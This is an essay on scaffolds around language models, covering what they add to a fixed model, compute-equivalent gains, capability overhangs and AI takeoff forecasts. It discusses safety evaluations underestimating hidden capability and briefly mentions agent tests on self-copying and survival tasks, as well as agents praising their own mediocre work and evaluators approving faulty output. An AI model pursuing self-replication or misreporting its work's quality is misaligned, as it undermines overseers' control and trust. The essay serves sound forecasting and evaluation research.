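# Scaffolds around language models: what they add to a fixed model and how they bear on AI takeoff

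## What a scaffold does to a fixed model

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, checks and a control loop. When a coding assistant repairs software, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and feeds the result back to the model. Developers can change a scaffold much faster than they can train a model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for each of five major open-source coding scaffolds.

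That speed is why scaffolds come up in forecasts of AI progress. If existing models can do much more than people usually get out of them, a better scaffold could bring out that ability within weeks, without new chips or another training run. Some writers conclude that scaffolds could bring forward the date when AI systems do most AI research. Others think that early gains leave fewer for later, or that training soon builds into the model whatever a scaffold had added. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a scaffold does to a fixed model, one whose weights (the numbers set by training) do not change.

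Many 2026 sources call a scaffold a "harness". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes them. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the running program keeps reassembling the parts. Their own definition of a harness excludes the model's weights, its training data and the thing the agent works on, such as the code under repair. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, does not require fine-tuning but does require four elements: a loop, tools, active management of the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

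### Training, inference compute and the scaffold

Training changes the model's weights. It includes the first large run on text and post-training, the later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and more of it allows longer reasoning or more attempts. A scaffold changes the text that goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out.

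An early experiment shows how the effects of training differ from those of a scaffold. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a scaffold that prompted Google's PaLM models to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search. At 8 and 62 billion parameters, the models did worse with this scaffold than with any of three simpler prompting methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 worked examples, the same scaffold gave the best results of the four methods. Fine-tuning is post-training, so this improvement is not an effect of the scaffold on a fixed model.

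The effects of scaffold and inference compute are harder to separate, because elaborate scaffolds usually use more compute. Gertler and his co-authors cite a comparison in which one model received the same prompt, for a video game maker, in two setups. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. A fuller scaffold with several agents took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. Nobody gave the single agent $200 to spend, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the design. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison, between the bug-fixing scaffold of that name and a bare command line. With GPT-4 Turbo, the scaffold solved 18% of 300 bugs at $1.67 per solved bug, while the command line solved 11% at $1.46.

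Published summaries often group scaffolds with methods that change the model itself. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys "post-training enhancements", which include fine-tuning as well as prompts and scaffolds. Its estimates of compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement) therefore do not all describe a fixed model. The enhancements raise running costs by anything from nothing to a hundredfold or more.

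A fixed model can do more than its answer to a single prompt shows, because that answer has to come entirely from the prompt and what the model learned in training. The model cannot open the file with the bug, run the code to test a guess, or return to a mistake that only becomes visible later. A skilled programmer would also do badly if they had to dictate a repair over the telephone without opening the file. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as a solution to a problem of expression. Better wording can clarify the task, but it cannot supply missing facts or keep track of a situation that changes as the work goes on.

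### One bug, step by step

The basic loop of today's coding agents goes back to *ReAct*. The model writes a thought and an action, the scaffold carries out the action, and the result comes back as an observation. In the paper's notation, the context at step *t* is

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the record of every observation *o* and action *a* so far, and the model produces its next action from that record. A thought counts as an action that has no effect on the outside world. It only lengthens the context, so that later steps can build on it.

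Suppose a calendar program has a bug that makes one of its tests fail for 29 February. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would handle a request to fix it. The scaffold first assembles the context: standing instructions, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, any notes the user keeps for the project, the current folder, and finally the request. It also adds a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its arguments. These include tools for running shell commands, updating a plan and searching the web.

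The model might then output a short thought (reproduce the failure first) and a request to run the test. The request is only text, so nothing happens on the computer until the scaffold turns it into a command and runs it. The scaffold captures the output, which gives the name of the failing test, the error and the line number, then adds it to the record and calls the model again. Codex sends the whole record each time, which would require far more processing over hundreds of calls if the servers could not reuse the computation for the part that has not changed.

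The model's next outputs are commands to search for the date function and open the file. How much the scaffold returns is a design choice. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at once, and if a search finds more than 50 matches, it returns none and suggests a narrower query. It also runs a syntax checker on every edit. If the model's replacement code lacks a bracket, SWE-agent discards the edit and returns the error with the lines around it, so the mistake uses up one step but doesn't cause a confusing crash later. The model then outputs a valid edit and a command to rerun the test, which passes.

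The record grows during a run, but every model has a context window, which limits how much text one call can hold. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five observations to one line each. Once the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A Codex run ends when the model sends the user a message without requesting another tool. This leaves stopping to the model, which may continue for a long time, so many scaffolds add an outside limit. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per bug and submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out.

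The loop removes some failures and introduces others. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the model's failures when it reasoned without looking anything up, and for none when it used the loop. But 47% of the failures with the loop came from faulty reasoning, including runs stuck repeating the same step, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

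There is also some doubt about why the loop helped. Experiments in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) suggest that the gain came from the worked examples in the prompt. On AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, performance depended on how closely those examples resembled the task, and alternating thought and action contributed little. The examples are also part of the scaffold, so the gain would still come from the scaffold, but it might not carry over to a task for which nobody has written a close example.

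### Where the gain comes from

Tools are the most obvious source of a scaffold's gains. In the calendar example, the test run produced a line number that no wording of the prompt could have supplied, and the edit changed a real file. A tool can also make a model perform worse. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many editors for humans do, and GPT-4 Turbo fixed fewer bugs with it than with no search tool. The model tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window.

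Managed memory can help a model because extra information sometimes makes it perform worse. SWE-agent, for example, solved fewer bugs when it kept the full record than when it shortened old observations. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the whole scaffold as context management, with the aim of giving the model what is useful at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that in long coding runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up the job too early as its context window filled up. The problem persisted when the record was summarised, but went away when the window was cleared entirely and a fresh agent started from a file that described the state of the work and the next steps. The drawback is that the new agent lacks anything the file leaves out.

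The same engineer's later scaffold, which built the $200 game maker, divided the work. A planner turned a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features in ten stages, and a second agent built one feature at a time. Without the planner, the builder started writing code straight away and produced a poorer application. Dividing a task puts less into the context at once and allows each piece to be checked separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task into the smallest possible elements and gives them to the model one step at a time. A mistake in the plan spreads into everything built on it, so Anthropic's engineer kept the planner away from technical detail.

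Finally, a scaffold can check answers or choose among several. It does this with a verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model told to find fault. The calendar program came with tests, but much work doesn't, and models are poor judges of what they have just written. The Anthropic engineer found that agents praised their own mediocre output, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the builder self-critical. Even so, early versions of the evaluator identified real faults and then approved the work anyway, and it took several rounds of rewriting its prompt before its grades looked reasonable.

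### The arithmetic of long tasks and repeated attempts

Take a task of 20 steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Now let the scaffold check every step, and let the check repair four errors in five without ever spoiling a correct step. The error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and

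$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

The model is the same in both cases. The effect looks even larger when measured by the task length at which success drops to a half, which is 13 or 14 steps without the check and about 69 with it. Modest improvements per step can therefore make a large difference to the length of task an agent completes.

Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, finds results both above and below what it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent calls to software services, includes almost exactly the example above. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when given them one at a time, so the formula predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20. The observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from grading, since the benchmark does not recheck every earlier segment of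 a chain. The rest is probably real, because a model that handles the early segments in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports cases where success on longer tasks was instead lower than the formula gives. Qwen3 30B, a smaller open model, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula gives 33.0%, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. The suggested explanation is that an agent that has made a wrong call or formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it, so one error makes the next more likely.

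If that is right, a run's success depends most on whether it recovers after going wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r* or fails for good with probability *b*. A contaminated run recovers before it fails with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), so the "four errors in five" of the example corresponds to an *r* four times *b*. With the paper's illustrative numbers, survival over a long run depends mainly on *r*. Agents seem to have a low *r* on their own. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. External checks, such as a syntax checker or a test suite, raise *r*.

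Repeated attempts work by a different calculation. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.2 per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

To turn this into a success rate of 89%, the scaffold needs a perfect verifier to identify the correct attempt. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and that the scaffold submits the first accepted answer. Each attempt then produces an accepted correct answer with probability 0.2 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.08. The success rate after ten attempts is about 69%. With unlimited attempts it rises only to 0.2/0.28, or 71%, because more sampling doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

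Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this ceiling holds for any compute budget. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, they found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. When they penalized wrong submissions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Choosing the right answer from many attempts is harder without an automatic verifier. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, repeatedly attempted competition mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. But when the final answer was the most common one, or the one a second model scored highest, results stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts. The correct answers were too rare among the wrong ones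 for either method to pick out.

The other assumption was that attempts fail independently. A 20% success rate can mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, or that it always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest. In the second case, ten attempts still solve only 20% of the problems. If the model has a 40% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others, ten attempts solve about 50%. Success rates vary across real problem sets too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work that attributes the slow growth of coverage under repeated sampling to very unequal success rates across problems, with a long tail of hard ones.

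### What a scaffold cannot supply

Repeated attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding on any of them. A scaffold can supply facts and tools, give the model a better view of the problem, catch errors and pick out good answers, but some call to the model still has to produce the right idea. The $200 game maker is a small example. It worked, unlike the $9 version, but neither made it clear to users that they had to create characters before they could fill a level. The engineer attributed this to a gap in the model's intuition about products, which the scaffold had not been built to fill.

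The model also has to be good enough to use the scaffold. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and got poor results. Llama 3's context window of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) was too small for the work.

A scaffold also can't provide a reliable verifier where none exists. A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but nobody has a program that can determine whether a research question deserves a year of work. A second model can assess that, but with the weaknesses that Anthropic's evaluator showed. A scaffold can save notes from one run for the next, but the model's weights don't change, so anything it reuses from those notes has to fit in its context.

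### Elicitation gap, overhang and takeoff

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does as people usually run it and what it could do with the best prompts, tools and scaffold. Nobody can measure it in full, because nobody knows the best scaffold. Each improvement on a fixed model only shows that the gap was at least that large. This makes it hard to judge whether a model is safe to release, since a test with a mediocre scaffold can miss abilities that a user draws out later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by putting protective measures in place before measured capability reaches the level they consider dangerous.

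An overhang is capability that existing models and hardware could already deliver but that nobody has yet drawn out, so it can appear quickly. A large elicitation gap does not necessarily mean a large overhang. If a laboratory knows that a $200 run works where a $9 run fails, but mostly pays for the $9 run, there is a gap between usual and best performance but no hidden capability. An ability that would take several years of engineering to draw out is not an overhang in any useful sense either, because newer models might well get there first.

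Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. When it starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, and scaffolds could affect them differently. If a scaffold lets this year's model do research that would otherwise have to wait for next year's, takeoff starts up to a year earlier. The pace after that depends on what the systems can still improve, how much computing power they have for experiments, and how long the experiments take. Takeoff could therefore be slow or over within months, whether it starts early or late.

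## The view that much capability lies unused

The case for a large overhang starts from published results in which an addition that took little compute let a small model beat a much larger one. Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen examples in 2023 and expressed the gains as multiples of training compute. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of an essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treated such gains as one of three drivers that could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

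### What an addition is worth in training compute

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test may represent more progress than ten points on a quiz, or less. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert improvements into compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance $p$ without the technique.
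2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$ when it uses the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide the two: $\text{CEG} = C'/C$.

The third step is the hard one because it usually requires a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by looking for published cases in which a smaller model with the technique beats a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

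Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how this works. It can call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer did better than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The ratio is

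$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 21,$$

which the survey reports as a CEG above 20. On another set of questions Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, although it had a translator to call.

The figure of 20 comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which had no calculator, so on the mathematics questions it partly measures the advantage of having one. It is also not a gain on a fixed model, because Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it to use its tools, at about 0.1% of the cost of the original training.

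Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, doesn't change the model's weights. With it, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it on two sets of mathematical word problems, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9. Generating the answers took up to ten times as much compute. But the largest PaLM had received too little training for its size, which made it easier to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate on data from newer models and mostly less mathematical tasks, they found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one even without the technique, and the method produced a meaningless number.

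LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is closer to what most people now mean by a scaffold. The model proposes several next steps, and the scaffold tries them out, for example by running the code, scores the results and explores the promising branches further. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a plain prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Neither model's training compute is public, but common estimates put GPT-4's at roughly ten times GPT-3.5's, which implies a CEG above 10. The search considers five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each, so it uses up to 80 times the inference compute of a single answer. The survey also gives a CEG of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, but Davidson and colleagues call that figure very uncertain because it comes from extending a line through two data points.

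The last example uses a trained verifier. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same problems but used without a verifier. The CEG is above 26, and the method uses about 200 times as much compute for inference.

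A CEG counts only training compute, so it can hide high running costs. The cost of running a model rises roughly with its number of parameters, so one answer from the large model costs about 26 times as much as one from the small model. Running the small model with its verifier costs 200 times as much as running it alone, which is nearly eight times the cost of the large model it beats. A company that can choose between the two should use the large one. But the situation that matters for takeoff is the frontier, where nobody can buy a model 26 times larger than the largest in existence, and heavy spending on inference may be the only way to reach that level of performance early.

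More recent work has the same difficulty in separating the effect of a better scaffold from the effect of spending more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Within each configuration, the scaffolds ranked in the same order by average score and by average cost. Extra inference may have produced the higher scores. But an agent that reaches more levels also works for longer, so some of the extra cost may be a result of success.

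### How far the numbers can be trusted

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other researchers, who had reasons to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well. When a benchmark offered several valid comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest CEG. A CEG can also be high because extra training does little for a particular benchmark, so almost any improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers) had a CEG of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the estimates in that set implausibly high.

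The survey has less evidence about scaffolds than its headline result suggests. Most of the techniques have a CEG above 5, but LATS is the only entry in the scaffold category with a CEG. The others had too little data or were tested on tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as playing Minecraft or running chemistry equipment. No amount of training compute would let a bare model do those tasks, so $C'$ does not exist for them. The survey suggests comparing agent scaffolds with each other instead, but in 2023 there were few results to compare.

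The gains are also mostly narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic, and a verifier trained on mathematics problems helps with mathematics, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. No one knows how the gains combine. Multiplying the figures for chain of thought, LATS and verification gives 9 × 10 × 26 = 2,340. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain on any one task to be much lower than such a product, because several techniques may correct the same errors, but they had too little data to say how much lower.

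I still think the survey is good evidence for a weaker claim, that on some tasks researchers found ways to improve a model as much as several times the training compute would, at a small fraction of the training cost.

### From compute to months

To turn a CEG into time, suppose that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years it has grown by $g^t$, and a plain model catches up with the scaffolded one when $g^t$ equals the CEG. In months, the time gained is

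$$\text{months gained} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{CEG})}{\ln(g)}.$$

If compute grows fivefold a year, a CEG of 5 equals 12 months of growth and a CEG of 20 equals about 22 months. Quadrupling the CEG less than doubles the time because the plain models' compute grows exponentially.

This version of the calculation assumes that new models improve only because they use more compute. Developers also find better training methods, so the same compute produces a better model each year. Aschenbrenner estimates this gain at half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, it makes plain models advance as if their compute grew about 16-fold a year. At that rate, the CEG of 5 equals 7 months of progress and the CEG of 20 about 13.

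| Technique and test | CEG | Inference cost | Months gained, compute alone (5x a year) | Months gained, with better training methods (16x a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, newer models | 1.2 to 2 | up to 10x | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Chain of thought, PaLM on mathematics | about 9 | up to 10x | 16 | 10 |
| LATS on HumanEval | above 10 | 80x | 17 or more | 10 or more |
| Toolformer, best benchmarks | above 20 | unchanged | 22 or more | 13 or more |
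| Verifier on mathematics | above 26 | 200x | 24 or more | 14 or more |

A gain expressed in months applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured. A gain of 13 months on arithmetic with a calculator does not bring automated AI research 13 months closer. Estimating that effect would require the CEG of a scaffold on AI research itself, which the survey does not give.

The value of a scaffold in months also depends on how fast plain models improve. If spending on training levelled off and plain models advanced only as if their compute doubled each year, a CEG of 5 would be worth 28 months. Aschenbrenner himself expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending. If takeoff had not happened by then, scaffolds would have a larger effect on its date.

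### An earlier curve and a steeper one

A one-off gain moves the curve of progress earlier without making it steeper. On a logarithmic scale, plain models follow a line whose height at time $t$ is $t \ln g$. A scaffold with a constant CEG adds a fixed amount:

$$t \ln g + \ln(\text{CEG}) = \left(t + \frac{\ln(\text{CEG})}{\ln g}\right)\ln g.$$

This is the same line, shifted to the left. If a particular level of ability starts a takeoff, AI systems reach that level sooner but approach it at the same speed.

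Adopting a scaffold can look like an acceleration in progress. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and that developers also adopt a scaffold with a CEG of 5 within one year. Effective compute grows 25-fold that year, twice the usual rate on a logarithmic scale. The next year, growth returns to fivefold. Someone who measured only the first year could easily mistake the one-time gain for the start of a runaway process.

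A lasting acceleration would need continual new gains, each multiplying the ones before. If scaffolds improved by a factor of 2 every year, fivefold annual growth would become tenfold. Davidson and colleagues think some techniques have little room left to improve. For example, majority voting is an obvious way to choose among answers, and there may not be a much better one. They expect more from tools and agent designs, and point out that LATS had already outperformed earlier agents such as ReAct. However, when a new scaffold replaces an old one, only its improvement over the old one adds to growth. Scaffolds that help write better scaffolds could keep producing gains, but that idea needs its own assessment.

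The size of this stream has proved difficult to estimate. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which makes quantitative risk assessments of leading models, extended the survey's analysis to ask how the total CEG grows over time. This growth matters for risk assessment because a stolen or openly released model can become more capable for years afterwards. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well the techniques combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages expressed as compute.

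### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner calls these gains "unhobbling". In his account, training gives a model much raw ability, but obvious handicaps keep people from using it. For example, language models did badly on hard mathematics problems when they had to answer instantly, as a person would, and chain-of-thought prompting removed that handicap with almost no effort.

He lists six kinds of unhobbling. Chain of thought, scaffolds and tools can work with a fixed model. The other three, reinforcement learning from human feedback, longer context windows and later improvements in post-training, generally change the model. His evidence mixes the two groups. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, performance with the same GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and to nearly 40% by 2024 with better post-training, tools and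 scaffolds. Training produced at least the first gain, and the published figures he cites don't separate the effect of training from that of tools and scaffolds in the second. He cites the range of 5 to 30 from Davidson and colleagues for the general size of the gains, so his forecast is not independent evidence of that size.

His best example for scaffolds is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-4 solved about 2% of them without an agent scaffold, while Devin, a commercial coding agent, solved between 14% and 23%. The comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that most of that gain was a one-off from letting the model run commands and see the results, and that later refinement added less. On a smaller selection of the bugs, a later version of GPT-4 with a bare command line solved more than half as many as it did with their carefully designed scaffold. The model versions and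 bug sets differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable.

The boldest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is what he calls the "test-time compute overhang". He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently were equivalent to a few minutes of human work, and millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. If a model could use millions of tokens as well as a person uses months, he argues, its abilities would rise enormously even if each token were no better.

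He estimates the potential gain from research on the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. At that rate, four extra orders of magnitude of inference compute would replace about three of training compute, which he compares to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Three orders of magnitude is a CEG of 1,000, which by the formula above is worth about 30 months, even when better training methods count too.

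That depends on whether real work behaves like Hex, where the rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives partial support. Larger token budgets substantially raised leading models' scores, but the gains varied widely across benchmarks and the curves levelled off. According to the paper, a flat curve may also reflect the test set-up, since another scaffold might have made better use of the same budget. A single ratio for trading inference compute against training compute, like the one Aschenbrenner took from Hex, therefore seems unlikely to hold across tasks.

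He did not expect scaffolds alone to release this overhang. He thought that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to notice their own errors, and that a somewhat better base model than GPT-4 would probably be needed. He also described unhobblings as "likely finite" and acknowledged that they might not be enough to turn a chatbot into a colleague. His forecast could therefore come true mainly through training, with scaffolds contributing less.

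Aschenbrenner argues that the usefulness of AI could jump even if its ability grows smoothly, because adopting it takes work. A model that can do parts of a job is only useful after a company has changed its procedures and built software around the model's weaknesses. This takes a long time, and a better model may arrive before the company has finished. An AI that can join a company as a remote employee would need much less of this preparation, because it could read the documents, attend the meetings and use the existing software. Companies might therefore miss much of the value of the intermediate models and then gain a great deal at once, which he calls a "sonic boom" effect.

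The argument is plausible for an insurance company with old software and cautious managers. It is weaker for takeoff, where the work that matters happens in AI laboratories. Their staff build the models, write their own tools and can reorganise a project in days, so they are likely to get much of the value of the intermediate models as soon as it becomes available.

### The agency overhang

*The Agency Overhang* (2023) made a related argument soon after the release of GPT-4, when hobbyists were building the first popular agent scaffolds. One of these, AutoGPT, had GPT-4 write its own list of subtasks, store notes and work through the list. The post noted that models were already better than people at many tasks that take a person a moment, but poor at carrying out a plan of many steps. It argued that a better scaffold or a new kind of training could close this gap within weeks or months.

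This is an overhang because the other abilities are already in place. A system that learned planning along with everything else would become dangerous gradually, and people would have time to notice. If planning comes last, it is added to knowledge and speed that are already superhuman in places. The agent scaffolds of 2023 also worked with any base model, so an improvement for one model could be applied to the next on the day of its release. The post concludes that testing the bare model for safety is not enough, and that developers should stop training more powerful models until they understand agents built on weaker ones.

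The scaffolds of 2023 did not close the gap. Kinniment and colleagues, in an evaluation described by Davidson and colleagues, tested four agent designs on tasks related to an AI's ability to survive and copy itself. The agents could usually do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none succeeded at the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. METR later reached nearly 40% on its own tasks, but this took about a year after GPT-4's release and included more post-training. These results count against the idea that GPT-4 needed only a better scaffold, though they don't refute the general argument, which allows for any way of closing the gap.

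### The claim that people underestimate the overhang

*We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* (Gabriel Alfour, 2025) argues more broadly that the newest models probably have a lot of untapped capability. Alfour draws on his experience studying open-source models at the AI company Conjecture. He says people discovered most of GPT-3's known capabilities only after its release, as they learned to prompt it and build around it, and that companies now race to train the next model while the current one is still poorly understood. Many safety plans, he argues, depend on acting when a model reaches a set level in tests, which may be too late if its real capability is already well past that level. He adds that people tend to treat unknown capabilities as if they did not exist.

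The last step is the most persuasive, because a test with a mediocre scaffold can only underestimate the model's capability. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat every measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound. But a lower bound can be just below the true value or far below it, and Alfour's argument doesn't establish which.

When Alfour was asked for an example of something useful that existing models could do but nobody was getting them to do, he named methods instead: better prompting, fine-tuning, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), scaffolds and sampling. He added that in three years people would know much more about how to use today's models, just as they had learned much in the previous three, so failing to think of an example now is weak evidence against unused capability. I think he is right about the direction, but his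 argument makes the claim hard to test in the meantime. Several critics doubted that the overhang was large, and one proposed estimating its size by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if given the best possible elicitation.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an experiment close to what Alfour has in mind. Stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose weights stayed fixed. Across 3,900 test items, the best scaffold raised its accuracy far above the bare model's. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself achieved only part of this gain. An evaluator who had tested the small model alone, or with its own scaffold, would have badly underestimated what it could do with a scaffold written by a stronger model.

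It is less clear that the ability already lay unused in the small model. The most successful scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark by having the model extract the facts in a fixed format and then working out the answer with ordinary code. Much of the intelligence was in that code, which the stronger model had supplied. Where the ability came from hardly matters to a safety evaluator, since someone might misuse the combined system, but it matters a lot for forecasting takeoff. Open-ended research offers fewer regularities of this kind, and a laboratory that already has the stronger model could use it directly.

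Theory also gives a reason to think that a scaffold can add something a single call to a model lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which "student" models learned from the results of "teachers" that used scaffolds. Students of the same size as their teachers performed worse than them. The explanation relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, $NL \not\subseteq TC^0$, which says roughly that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve certain problems that need very little memory, such as finding whether a route exists through a network. A model that writes only a short chain of thought has a similar limit, while a scaffold can carry out the search one step at a time. Larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap, so the limit depends on the model and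 how it is used.

Alfour expects a pause in training to make people notice an overhang. While new models keep arriving, better use of an old one attracts little attention because a new model soon outperforms it anyway. If training stopped, whether by agreement or because progress had stalled, any further gains in capability would have to come from better use of existing models. He suggests that governments and companies might then need to withdraw models they had thought safe, which would be impossible for models whose weights anyone can download.

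## The view that early work on scaffolds makes the later rise slower

If unused capability is dangerous because it can appear all at once, one response is to put it to use early, while models are still too weak to do much harm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was considering whether ARC Evals (later METR) should publish what it learned about agents built on language models. He favoured publishing even though it could help others build better agents, partly because he thought faster progress on scaffolds would do much less harm than many people worried about AI supposed.

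Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models at the time. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a little more money could raise performance sharply. Christiano called neglected gains of this kind "dry tinder". As AI becomes more profitable, companies invest more and make these easy improvements within a short time, possibly just as models become powerful enough to be dangerous. If engineers make the same improvements years earlier, fewer are left for that period, and performance then rises more slowly.

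### A day now for half a day later

An example with invented numbers shows how early work could slow a later rise. Suppose models without scaffolds advance by one unit a year, and good scaffolds would add one more unit. AI becomes risky at level 2 and can take over AI research at level 4. In one case, nobody works on scaffolds until money arrives in the third year, and companies then get half of the available gain. In the other, engineers get all of it in the first year.

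| | Level after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches level 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds neglected until year 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 years |
| Scaffolds improved in year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 years |

The early work brings level 2 forward by a year but level 4 by only half a year, so the risky stretch between them lasts two years instead of one and a half. Level 4 moves less because later spending would have produced half of the gain anyway. If later spending would have produced all of the gain, the early work would lengthen the stretch by a full year without changing when level 4 arrives.

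Christiano also guessed about half. He thought that speeding up AI progress by one day through better scaffolds would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for reducing risk as a day now. By then, researchers could study failures in systems close to the ones they worry about. Governments also seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do, and he thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier.

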